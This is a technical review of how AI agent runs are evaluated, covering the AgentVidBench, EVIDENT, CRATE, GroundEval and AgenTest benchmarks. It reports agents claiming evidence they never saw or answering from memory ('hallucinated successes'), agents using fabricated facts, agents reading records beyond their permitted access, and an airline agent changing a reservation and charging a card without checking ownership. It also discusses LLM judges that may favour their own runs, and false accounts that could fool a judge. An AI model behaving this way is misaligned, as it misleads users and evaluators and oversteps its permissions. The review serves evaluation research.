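An and colleagues describe no comparable review of the milestones, so a mistake by GPT-5 could end up in the evaluation. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used a model to draft intermediate goals, 2,814 subgoals for 305 computer tasks, but people checked the drafts and corrected them where necessary. *OSWorld-Pro* includes only tasks whose subgoals depend on one another in sequence, so agents have less freedom to choose a route than they do with the AgentVidBench milestones.

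### Five dimensions and one score

The main judge is Claude Opus 4.7. It reads the question, the options, the milestones and the agent's run, but neither the official answer nor the original note. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns full marks | What loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Task understanding | The agent follows every condition in the question | Treating "first" as "any" |
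| Evidence coverage | The run contains the evidence for every milestone | Never finding the laptop close-up |
| Evidence grounding | What the agent claims to have observed matches the milestones | Misreading a digit |
| Evidence completeness | The agent checks all the relevant parts of the video | Stopping at the first match |
| Reasoning faithfulness | The answer follows from the evidence the agent gathered | Adding the numbers wrongly |

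Completeness applies only to questions that need a wider search, such as counting or finding the last occurrence of something. An and colleagues decide whether it applies to each question in advance, so this does not vary between agents. It does not apply to the laptop question, because a single close-up contains both numbers.

The trajectory score is the average over the dimensions that apply, divided by 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

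trajectory score = total points / (2 × number of dimensions that apply)

Suppose a video shows ten handshakes, and an agent searches the whole video but finds only nine. The judge could give the agent 2 for understanding, 1 for coverage, 2 for completeness and 2 for faithfulness. The agent gets 0 for grounding, because the rubric gives no grounding points if the value that determines the answer is wrong. The trajectory score is then 7 / 10 = 0.70, although the answer gets 0 for accuracy.

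The judge also labels each milestone as covered, partial, incorrect or missing. These labels produce a separate milestone coverage rate, in which a covered milestone counts as 1, a partial one as 0.5, and the others as 0.

### How An and colleagues tested the scores

To find out what the milestones had lost, An and colleagues also had the judge score runs against the original notes. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.762 across the five dimensions, ranging from 0.656 for task understanding to 0.837 for reasoning faithfulness. Details specific to one route, such as timestamps, appeared in 85 of the 100 notes and in only one of the milestone lists.

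The milestones thus preserve much of what the judge used in the notes. But a correlation of 0.762 means that one set of scores leaves about 40% of the variation in the other unexplained. Some of that difference may come from the unfair penalties that An and colleagues wanted to remove, and some may come from useful detail that GPT-5 dropped. Showing which reference gives better results would require comparing both sets of scores with human scores for the same runs, but An and colleagues compared human scores only with those from the judge that used milestones.

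In that comparison, two of the authors rated 100 runs on 20 questions without knowing which system had produced them. Their overall scores correlated with the judge's at 0.77. By dimension, the correlations were 0.75 for grounding, 0.71 for coverage, 0.60 for completeness, 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.39 for task understanding. An and colleagues attribute the last figure to a lack of variation, since most runs received full marks on that dimension.

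Another test used 600 runs by two Gemini models. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, gave an average score of 0.922 to runs with the right answer and 0.456 to the rest. An and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation because the judge does not receive the official answer. However, GPT-5 had the answer when it wrote the milestones, which can include values such as "CF-19". The judge may therefore be able to work out the answer and recognise a wrong one, which would make the test less independent.

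Two tests with altered runs are more convincing. In one, An and colleagues wrote runs for 50 questions that confidently stated the right answer and gave plausible reasons, but contained no observations. These runs scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for real runs on the same questions. In the other test, they removed all evidence for one milestone from a real run. The score fell by 0.41 on average, and in 73% of cases the judge lowered its label for exactly that milestone.

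The judge never watches the video, so it cannot detect a false account that contains all the right details. An and colleagues acknowledge that someone who already knew the answer could write one. When the agent uses tools, the log at least shows which observations it requested. EVIDENT checks more directly whether the agent saw the evidence.

### When accuracy and trajectory scores diverge

An and colleagues tested models on their own and inside four agent systems. The best results mostly came from Video-ReAct, a system they built. Its main model chooses which part of the video to inspect, and at what frame rate and resolution. The last column of the table shows estimated scores for the wrong runs, assuming that the right runs averaged 0.922, as they did in the validation test.

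| Main model in Video-ReAct | Accuracy | Trajectory score | Milestone coverage | Estimated score of wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

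Claude Opus 4.7 has an accuracy of 0.54 and a trajectory score of 0.79. A run with a wrong answer adds nothing to accuracy but can earn partial credit in the trajectory score, as in the handshake example, so the gap doesn't mean that 25% of runs were sound but ended in a wrong answer. It does show that the wrong runs scored fairly well, because they would have averaged about 0.54 even if every right run had scored 1.

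One possible explanation is that the agent searched well and then made a mistake. Averaged over 20 model configurations, Video-ReAct covered 86% of the milestones for finding the right moment, but only 45% of those for counting. Counting errors were the most common fault, at 29.3 per 100 questions, followed by visual mistakes at 23.0. The main model also never receives the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzes the frames and describes what they show, so Claude could plan a sensible search and still receive a wrong count.

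But in some failures, the earlier work was flawed. Per 100 questions, the judge found 17.6 conflicts between evidence and answer, 15.2 cases of settling on an idea too early, and 14.7 incomplete searches. The conference abstract of *AgentVidBench* also says that agents often settle on an answer too early and fail to verify it.

The other explanation is that the judge was lenient. Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own runs and may have favoured them. The estimate in the table for Claude's wrong runs is no higher than for Qwen's, which is some evidence against this. On the 600 Gemini runs, Claude gave the wrong ones a lower average score (0.456) than GPT-5 (0.501) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.571) did. But that test included no runs by Claude, so it cannot rule out favouritism.

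All three judges could also be more lenient than people. The correlation of 0.77 with human ratings does not rule this out, because adding 0.1 to every judge score would not change the correlation. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, shows that a judge's design can affect its leniency. A judge that scored steps separately gave an average of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. A judge that read the whole run, as in AgentVidBench, scored too high about as often as too low.

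Judges' leniency may also depend on the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 1,106 runs by four web agents and found that judges accepted stronger agents' failures more often because those failures were more convincing. The higher estimates for Claude and Qwen could therefore reflect better searches or more convincing mistakes.

The evidence fits competent searching with faulty perception better than it fits a judge that rewards confident writing. Publishing the average human and judge scores for the 100 rated runs, separately for right and wrong answers, would be an easy way to test whether the judge is lenient. An and colleagues report only correlations and say that the two sets of scores rank the systems similarly.

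### Valid routes that milestones can miss

A milestone list can still leave out a valid route, because it comes from one person's note. Suppose the laptop video has only one close-up of a laptop. An agent could find it and read both numbers without identifying the interviewee, and its answer would be fully justified. A strict judge could mark the first milestone as missing and give 1 point instead of 2 for coverage. With full marks on the other three dimensions that apply, the trajectory score would be 7/8, or 0.875.

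The penalty is small here, but it could be larger for tasks with less overlap between solutions. Different searches of a video usually have to end at the same moments in the footage. But a web agent may find a fact in many places or derive it from other facts, and a programmer can fix a bug in several ways. Milestones for such tasks would have to describe alternatives that the original annotator may not have considered.

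*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) allows for alternative routes by merging successful runs into one reference for each of 47 software bugs. Each reference combines at least five runs whose fixes passed the tests, with a single path where the runs took equivalent actions and branches where they differed. A new run can match any branch, and the reference used to score it never includes that run's own steps.

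This method needs no human solution, but it can only recognise routes that agents have already taken. Sahoo and colleagues allow any passing run into the reference, so poor routes may become part of the standard. They classified 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs as "Lucky Passes" because the agent succeeded despite faults such as blind retries or a lack of testing. Milestones avoid this problem because a person first works out what evidence the answer requires.

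### The limits of 100 questions

The small number of questions makes close comparisons unreliable. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

An accuracy of 54% is therefore compatible with a true figure between about 44% and 64%. The real uncertainty may be slightly greater because some questions share a video. Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise, but many differences remain unclear. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Video-ReAct was 7 points more accurate than the model alone, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 16. With Qwen3.5 27B, the gain was clear, at 28 points with an interval from 19 to 37.

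Differences in trajectory score also need to be read with caution, because two judges scoring the same run differed by 0.10 to 0.11 on average. Much of this disagreement may cancel out over 100 questions, but a difference of 0.01 between Claude and Qwen is no reason to prefer either.

An and colleagues attribute the benchmark's size to the shortage of suitable videos with open licences and the "labor-intensive" work of writing questions and solutions. They do not report how many hours this work took. Wang and colleagues spent more than 5,000 person-hours on OSWorld-Pro, with annotators taking 5 to 20 hours per task to label model runs. The resulting 67,264 labels were enough to compare judges with people on each aspect of a step. On a measure of agreement with the labels, the best judge came close to people on whether a subgoal was complete (94.3 versus 97.6), but scored much lower on whether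 it was feasible (61.9 versus 91.6).

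## Checking that the agent saw the evidence in EVIDENT

The AgentVidBench judge doesn't have access to the video, so it can't check much of what an agent reports seeing. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead checks agents' answers against saved screenshots. It studies graphical user interface (GUI) agents, which operate a website by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

In one run, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition and offers resources for managing it. But the agent had reached a list of search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen. The agent had apparently answered from its training.

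### The tasks and their evidence checks

EVIDENT has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. They fall into three types, according to the gap between the user's request and what the site shows:

- **Semantic grounding (77 tasks):** the user and the site use different words. A user asks the National Weather Service site about a "storm warning board", which the site calls alerts or warnings.
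- **Contextual inference (71 tasks):** the user's situation implies a requirement. Someone with a tiny apartment wants IKEA furniture for a cousin who sometimes sleeps over.
- **Visual grounding (72 tasks):** the agent has to use an image, icon or layout. A user wants a sneaker listing on eBay with a visible authenticity badge.

Each task has a list of evidence checks, usually about three, that specify what the agent must observe to justify its answer. For the IKEA task, the agent must identify a compact piece of furniture for guests to sleep on, confirm on the product page that it would not dominate the room, and consider visible details such as its price or dimensions. Like milestones, the checks allow different routes, and here they also allow different products. They do not record the step at which the evidence appears, so people would have to mark that separately.

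Annotators wrote the checks under guidelines that required each fact to be visible on the screen, necessary for the answer and independent of any one answer. They considered a fact necessary if the answer would be a lucky guess without it.

To test whether other people would require the same evidence, two annotators each wrote new checks for 50 random tasks without seeing the originals. A third annotator judged the two new sets equivalent on 48 of the tasks, and also found that the original checks followed the guidelines on 49. This is good evidence that the guidelines lead people to similar requirements, although one person made all the comparisons and nobody compared the new sets with the originals.

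Some published checks also seem stricter than the guidelines allow. In a task about an iPhone protection plan, one of the seven checks requires the agent to reach the purchase page or a related product page. The user only needs the plan's name, price and terms, which could appear on other pages.

### Extracting the evidence before judging it

Each agent gets up to 50 steps, and the software saves screenshots along the way. The main judge, an open model called Qwen3-VL-235B, never revisits the website, which may have changed since the run. It works in three stages:

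- **Extraction:** the judge copies the visible text from each screenshot and describes icons, badges, photos and other visual details. It must not assess whether the agent succeeded.
- **Mapping:** using only this text, the judge splits the agent's answer into claims. It then lists the evidence that might support each claim and each evidence check.
- **Decision:** the judge decides whether the evidence explicitly supports each one. It may not use general knowledge or the agent's own thoughts. If it would have to say that the evidence "suggests" or "implies" a reason the agent gave, it must mark that reason unsupported.

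Extraction comes first because a long run has too many images to judge well together. Shrinking them to fit into one request loses small details, and reading a few at a time loses the context of the rest. Nam and colleagues compared these options using the same judge and the same runs. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people:

| What the judge reads | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
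|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with earlier text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

But the judge cannot recover anything the extraction leaves out. In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and correctly described its round top and slim legs. The extraction from the product photo omitted these details, so all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried rejected a well-supported answer. An agentic judge could have gone back to the photo.

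### Three levels of success

Nam and colleagues score each run on three levels:

- **Task success:** the final answer appears to complete the task.
- **Evidence success:** the run also meets every evidence check.
- **Grounded success:** the evidence also supports every core claim in the answer.

Let s, e and g be 1 if the answer completes the task, the run meets the checks and the evidence supports the claims, and 0 otherwise:

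task success = s

evidence success = s × e

grounded success = s × e × g

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Varnholt that takes dogs and has parking. The agent searches a booking site, gets a list of names and prices, and answers "The Mill Hotel takes dogs and has free parking" without opening any of the hotels' pages.

| Check or claim | What the screenshots show | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Check: the hotel is in Varnholt | The Mill Hotel in a list of Varnholt hotels | Yes |
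| Check: the hotel takes dogs | Nothing | No |
| Check: the hotel has parking | Nothing | No |
| Claim: the Mill Hotel takes dogs | Nothing | No |
| Claim: the Mill Hotel has free parking | Nothing | No |

Even if both claims are true, the run has task success (s = 1) but neither evidence success (e = 0) nor grounded success (g = 0). Nam and colleagues call this a "hallucinated success". If the agent had opened the hotel's page and seen both facts, but had also called it the quietest hotel in town, the run would have evidence success. It would still lack grounded success if the judge treated that remark as a core claim, so longer answers have more ways to fail.

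Task success does not mean that an answer is correct. EVIDENT has no official answers, and the judge cannot look up the Mill Hotel, so the judge could easily award task success even if the hotel banned dogs.

### How often agents skipped the evidence

In May 2026, Nam and colleagues tested three commercial models and three small open ones:

| Agent | Task, English | Evidence, English | Grounded, English | Task, Korean | Evidence, Korean | Grounded, Korean |
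|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| MolmoWeb 8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Fara 7B | 57.1% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 54.3% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 24.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

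Gemini had the highest grounded success in both languages, but its grounded success was 31 points lower than its task success in English and 36 points lower in Korean. Claude's was 44 points lower in both languages.

The agents also lost points for different reasons. Across both languages, Claude had 64 task successes in which it didn't see the required evidence and 33 in which it saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence supported. Gemini had 28 of the first kind and 48 of the second. A developer would want the Claude agent to look at more pages and the Gemini agent to claim less about what it had seen.

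The gap between task success and grounded success depends on the tasks. For Gemini, it was 20 points on Korean semantic tasks and 46 on Korean visual tasks. Nam and colleagues also tried 45 tasks from another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, where task success was 43.1% and grounded success was 34.8%. Most of those requests name a specific destination or action, so agents have less to infer.

To test the main judge, people sorted 126 runs into four groups: failed, successful without the required evidence, successful with unsupported claims, and fully grounded. The judge's labels matched theirs for 91.3% of the runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.864. Agreement was lowest on visual tasks, at 85.7%. Nam and colleagues do not report how often two people agree on these labels, so it is unclear how much room the judge has to improve.

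Three annotators also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had labelled hallucinated successes, and all three agreed with the label on 25. The judge's findings of missing evidence are therefore usually right, at least for this agent. The review doesn't measure how often the judge fails to detect missing evidence, because it included only flagged runs.

The judge also sometimes confuses the levels of success. One agent used a site's search box and correctly answered that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning. The human annotator accepted the run as fully grounded, but the judge marked the task as failed because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page. Missing evidence should not affect task success under Nam and colleagues' definitions.

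### Is an unverified answer a failure?

Nam and colleagues defend their strict standard by pointing out that it measures verification separately from correctness, so a correct but unverified answer still counts as a task success. They also argue that a model cannot confirm from memory the facts their tasks depend on, such as prices, availability and appearance, because these facts change or are specific to one site.

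This defence works for the price of a protection plan, but less well for an example that Nam and colleagues examine in detail. A user with a finance background and no technical experience wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from the online-course site Coursera. The agent waited on the home page without clicking anything, then recommended the Google Data Analytics certificate. The page showed the course's title and provider, but not that it suited beginners.

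Nam and colleagues call the certificate "well-suited", but the run achieved only task success. A model could reasonably have learned from its training data that a well-known course is meant for beginners. The judge initially accepted the title as evidence that the course covers data analytics, but Nam and colleagues overruled it because the check required a description or curriculum. They acknowledge that their standard may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense.

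Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use a more lenient standard. Their judge penalises agents for contradicting the screenshots, inventing facts or failing to look at something they needed. It originally failed runs over minor points too, such as an agent's inference that people can take most Coursera courses for free without a certificate. Rosset and colleagues instructed the judge to separate such points from critical failures. A later revision explicitly listed common-knowledge inferences as minor points, and this corrected the verdicts on more than ten runs that the judge had wrongly failed.

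However, people can mistake a plausible guess for common knowledge. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators gave an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS parcel location because they sounded like normal UPS services. After reading the judge's reasoning, the annotator realised that none of them appeared in the screenshots. Unsupported claims can also be false. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight agents on web tasks and found that in 12.6% of runs, the agent used fabricated facts to support its final decision.

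Whether a fact needs checking also depends on what is at stake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address from 60 days ago. It can send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. In the simplest case, where the check is always right and the agent would otherwise ship the item, their analysis implies that checking is worthwhile when:

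cost of checking < chance the address is wrong × (cost of a wrong shipment − cost of not shipping)

Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking costs 1, and not shipping costs 5. If a wrong shipment costs 10, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent should skip the check. If a wrong shipment costs 40, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 35 = 3.5, so the agent should check.

Searching more can also make answers worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a search tool. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The computation used per correct response doubled.

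Even grounded success does not prove that the agent got its answer from the page. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), one model answered 44.5% of a set of difficult web-research questions without tools, given four attempts at each. When agents could search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found. An agent that remembers the answer and then finds a page confirming it can earn grounded success in EVIDENT. This is reasonable, because the user gets a verified answer, but it is weak evidence that the agent can discover facts it does not already know.

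Memory also seems to help agents find evidence. When Nam and colleagues told the Gemini agent not to use internal knowledge, the gap between task success and grounded success on Korean tasks shrank from 36 points to 18. But grounded success also fell, from 45.3% to 41.3%, because the agent completed far fewer tasks.

An unverified answer should count as a failure if the user asked what a particular site says, the fact may have changed, or a mistake would have serious consequences. For a stable and widely known fact, the agent should only need to say that it has not checked. The judge's instructions in EVIDENT do not include this exception. Nam and colleagues also do not report how many of the unverified answers were wrong, which would show how much the missing checks mattered to users.

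### Judging each step of a phone agent with CRATE

CRATE, the system Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) present in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, also turns screenshots into text before judging a run. It checks whether a phone agent completed its task, but not whether the agent saw the evidence for an answer.

For each step, a model receives the task, the screen before the action and the action itself. It records any relevant details on the screen and the effect the action should have. The model then reads all the notes and the final screenshot, lists the conditions stated in the task and checks each one. If any condition is unmet or unclear, the run fails. In one case, CRATE detected that an agent had opened only one of the two required articles.

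CRATE needs no human-written checks, but it may miss requirements that a user only implies. It also predicts the effect of each action without seeing the next screen. If a tap does nothing, the note may describe a change that never happened, although the note for the next step may contradict it.

Yang and colleagues tested CRATE on 116 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. With Qwen2.5-VL 72B as the judge, CRATE was right 93.0% of the time. An earlier method that uses only the final screen scored 91.2%. Since 89 of the runs had failed, a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored about 77%.

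They also recorded 62 runs on a real phone and compared CRATE with two simpler versions:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL | F1, Qwen2.5-VL | Accuracy, GPT-4o | F1, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on each step and the final screenshot (CRATE) | 83.9% | 0.815 | 80.6% | 0.760 |
| All actions and screenshots together | 58.1% | 0.649 | 79.0% | 0.745 |
| Final screenshot only | 82.2% | 0.731 | 77.4% | 0.611 |

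Qwen judged 16 more runs correctly when it wrote notes first than when it read all the screenshots together, but GPT-4o judged only one more correctly. The benefit may therefore be small for models that handle long inputs well, though EVIDENT found a large benefit with a newer Qwen model.

With Qwen, CRATE judged only one more run correctly than the version that saw just the final screenshot. CRATE recognised 22 of the 24 successful runs but wrongly passed eight failed ones. The screenshot-only version recognised 15 and wrongly passed two, so it would be the better choice for someone mainly worried about passing failed runs.

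CRATE's verdicts on individual steps are less reliable. In a version for detecting unsafe actions, the judge had to identify the first unsafe step in a run. An answer scored 100 points if it was exactly right and lost 20 points for each step it was off. The better of the two judge models averaged 28.8 points.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many tokens CRATE uses, how long it takes or what it costs. It makes one model call per step and one more to combine the notes, so a run with 47 screenshots and 46 actions takes 47 calls. Rosset and colleagues' judge made 65 calls for a run with the same number of screenshots. Both systems can make many of these calls in parallel, which shortens the wait.

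## Checking traces by program in GroundEval

EVIDENT and CRATE both need a model to turn screenshots into text before they can judge a run. When an agent works through tool calls, its log is already text in a fixed format that an ordinary program can read. GroundEval, released in June 2026, replaces the judge with such a program, which compares what the agent searched for, opened and cited with a description of what was true at the time and who had access to it.

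The test environment is a simulated company with nine systems, including email, the messaging service Slack, the issue tracker Jira and the document site Confluence. The company deals with 72 people in eight roles, and its history contains 22,530 events over 60 days. A simulator generated this history using fixed rules, so the correct answers do not depend on how a model interprets it.

### What the log contains and what the author declares

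The agent can search the company's records and fetch a record by name. An adapter, software that connects GroundEval to the agent, logs every call and its result.

The task's author supplies a configuration, which the GroundEval paper calls a contract. It declares which systems each role may read, which events cause which others, and where an agent must look before it may say that something did not happen. GroundEval uses the configuration to generate three kinds of question:

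| Track | Questions | What the agent must decide | What the program looks for in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 39 | Whether an expected event happened | The agent opened the relevant records before claiming that it did not |
| Perspective | 30 | Whether a certain person could have known something by a certain date | The agent used only records that the person could read by then |
| Counterfactual | 27 | Whether one event would have happened without another | The agent followed the declared cause, not just a plausible one |

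The agent answers in fixed fields, such as "exists: false", which the program can compare with the configuration. The score combines the answer and the trajectory:

score = (answer weight × answer score + trajectory weight × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the share of tool calls that broke a rule about access or time. If half the calls broke a rule, the agent keeps a quarter of its score. Because v is a share, extra calls that break no rule reduce the penalty. Seven violations in ten calls multiply the score by 0.09, but seven in 70 calls multiply it by 0.81.

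### One run, from log to score

One Silence question was whether anyone had created a Confluence page involving an employee, Jamie, on 2 March 2026 and, if not, which step in the process was missed. The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that no such page existed and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant page. It cited a Zoom meeting and a different Confluence page.

| What the program compares | Configuration | Agent's run | Result |
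|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The page exists | "exists: false" | Answer score 0.000 |
| Search | 11 records to look in, including the page itself, CONF-PROD-002 | Never fetched CONF-PROD-002 | Trajectory score 0.273 |
| Access and time | Rules for each system | No violations | v = 0 |

The published scores imply weights of 0.3 for the answer and 0.7 for the trajectory on this track, so the total is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

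The paper reports this run inconsistently. The trajectory score of 0.273 is 3/11, which suggests that the agent opened three of the 11 records, but the paper also reports its coverage of them as zero. The abstract lists the run's GroundEval score as 0.000, but that is the score for the answer alone.

The answer was also wrong, so outcome evaluation would have failed this run too. The log shows that the agent got it wrong because it never opened the page that would have contradicted its answer. The paper's other two worked examples also end in wrong answers, so none of the three shows the program catching a correct answer that the agent had no evidence for.

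### State validity

An answer is state-valid if the agent could have reached it under the task's limits on access, time and cause. A true answer can fail this test. Suppose a shop asks an agent why a clerk refused a refund on Wednesday. The agent opens the returns policy, which is the right document, but reads a version that someone edited on Friday. The explanation may be correct, but the clerk could not have relied on that text. The run would pass a check that the agent opened the policy, but it would fail a state check, which compares the date of the edit with Wednesday.

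In the paper's example, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known by 24 February about a design discussion between two colleagues. The discussion was recorded in Zoom transcripts, which her role did not allow her to read. The agent searched sensibly and found a meeting that all three had attended. It then fetched transcripts and concluded that she could have known, because it confused attending a meeting with being allowed to read transcripts. GroundEval flagged seven transcript fetches as violations.

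Those flags depend on the convention that an agent answering a question about Patty may use only what Patty could read. An auditor might reasonably open the transcripts to learn what the meeting covered, then check Patty's permissions separately. The program also equates "could have known" with having access to records, but Patty could have heard about the discussion over lunch.

The seven violations do not seem to have lowered the run's score. The averages for this track imply that the trajectory score has a weight of 0.6. The run's trajectory score is 0.384, and 0.6 × 0.384 is 0.230, the same score the paper reports as already adjusted for violations.

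### Results on 96 questions

The experiment used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with and without the tools:

| Track | Answer score, no tools | Answer score, with tools | Trajectory score | Share of calls in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 | 0% |
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 | 12.4% |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 | 0% |

Access to the records made the answers worse on two of the three tracks. Across all 96 questions, the average answer score fell from about 0.32 to 0.23. According to the paper, a small gain from tools may mean that a question's wording reveals its answer, but that does not explain a loss. One possible reason for the loss on the Silence track is that an agent that searches too little will keep reporting that things do not exist, while an agent without tools can only guess and will be right about half the time.

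### Where programs and judges disagreed

The paper also had two judges score the agent's answer about Jamie's page, showing them only the question and the agent's written response. Kimi-K2.6 gave it 0.9 and praised the agent for having gone through everything that happened on Confluence that day, while ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Because the judges had neither the log nor the correct answer, their scores show how persuasive an unsupported account can be, not how well a judge reads a trajectory. The judges in AgentProcessBench and EVIDENT do get a record of the run.

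A fairer comparison comes from Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a language for writing rules about traces. A rule can require, for example, that every search is eventually followed by a citation. Each rule has a weight, and the program computes:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find functions and classes in 16 Python code repositories. One rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to have appeared in a tool's output. They checked 1,917 traces with this rule and with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read each trace in full.

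The program and the judge agreed on 77.6% of traces, but kappa was only 0.09 because both rejected most answers. The program accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge accepts only answers that pass the program's rule, and rejects some of those too.

Their figures do not support this. If x is the share of traces that both accepted, the share that both rejected is 1 − 0.209 − 0.064 + x, or 0.727 + x. Then:

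x + (0.727 + x) = 0.776, so x ≈ 0.025

The judge therefore accepted 6.4% of the traces, and the program rejected more than half of those.

Either could have been wrong. The program accepts every refusal that contains no names or numbers, because there is nothing in it to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers from the two larger models passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals. The program could also reject a well-supported answer if the agent joined a folder and a file name into a path that no tool had printed. Only human labels for the same traces could show which was right more often.

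### Bugs that the final state does not reveal

A program can easily check the final state of a database, and τ²-Bench grades its customer-service agents mainly that way. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this misses. Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it without checking whose reservation it is and charges Bob's credit card. The database ends up the same as if Bob had asked.

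AgenTest first has a model collect business rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and general knowledge of the industry. It then turns each rule into a test with three parts, which for the airline could be:

- **Given:** the reservation belongs to someone other than the customer.
- **When:** the customer asks to add a bag.
- **Then:** the agent must not change the reservation.

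AgenTest sets up a database that meets the first condition and has a simulated customer make the request. A program checks structured facts in the log, such as ownership, the values passed to a tool or the order of calls. Claude Opus 5.5 judges conditions that depend on language, such as whether the customer clearly agreed to a charge. It must support each judgement with quotations from the log, and AgenTest discards any judgement whose quotations do not appear there. When the simulated customers behaved normally, programs could handle 85% of the checks.

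Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents from τ²-Bench with two models. Two of the researchers reviewed every run by hand and counted only the violations they could confirm.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct rules broken | 89 | 121 |
| Runs with a bug that the final state cannot reveal | 60% | 59% |
| Of these: database unchanged | 42% | 37% |
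| Of these: database changed, but to a state that a compliant run could produce | 18% | 22% |

All the percentages are shares of the runs in which a bug occurred. For DeepSeek, a bug occurred in 7.7% of 1,512 runs, or about 116, so the 60% is about 70 runs.

The share would probably differ in everyday use, because most of the simulated customers tried to provoke mistakes, for example by agreeing to a change before the agent had described it. With ordinary customers, only 1.2% of DeepSeek's runs had a bug. Quan and colleagues also left out a rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which DeepSeek's agents broke in 69.3% of the ordinary tests. Breaking that rule doesn't necessarily affect the data, so including it would probably have raised the share of hidden bugs.

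### Who writes the checks

GroundEval automatically drafts a contract that sets out what each program should look for. It runs the agent, logs which tools and records the agent uses, and bases the draft on that log. A validator rejects unusable drafts, such as those with an empty list of places to search, and a person reviews the rest. According to the GroundEval paper, a larger company therefore requires more sample runs rather than more configuration written by hand.

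But a draft is based only on what happened in the sample runs. If the agent never checks a customer's permission, the draft will not require that check, and the reviewer has to notice the omission. The paper acknowledges this and recommends drafting from a representative set of runs, which helps only if the agent performs the check in at least one of them.

Models can also write checks from a company's own rules. Reviewers judged 88.0% of AgenTest's 551 rules correct. One incorrect rule forbade duplicate items in an exchange, although the exchange tool explicitly allows them.

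In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) try to catch such errors automatically. A model reads a procedural manual and writes a set of checks and, separately, a formal description of what the manual permits. A solver then searches for sequences of tool calls that one accepts and the other rejects, and the system repairs the mismatch. This produced 285 tasks in six areas, some based on manuals of more than 50 pages. The solver can find only disagreements, so it misses an error if the model misreads a paragraph the same way both times.

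A program that checks traces can repeat the same mistaken verdict every time. When Quan and colleagues reviewed 281 failures reported by MANTRA's checks, they could confirm only 16 (5.7%) as rule violations. For AgenTest's own reports on the same model, the figure was 82.6%. Part of the gap may be due to the set-up, because MANTRA tells agents not to ask the customer for confirmation, and Quan and colleagues did not count failures that resulted from this.

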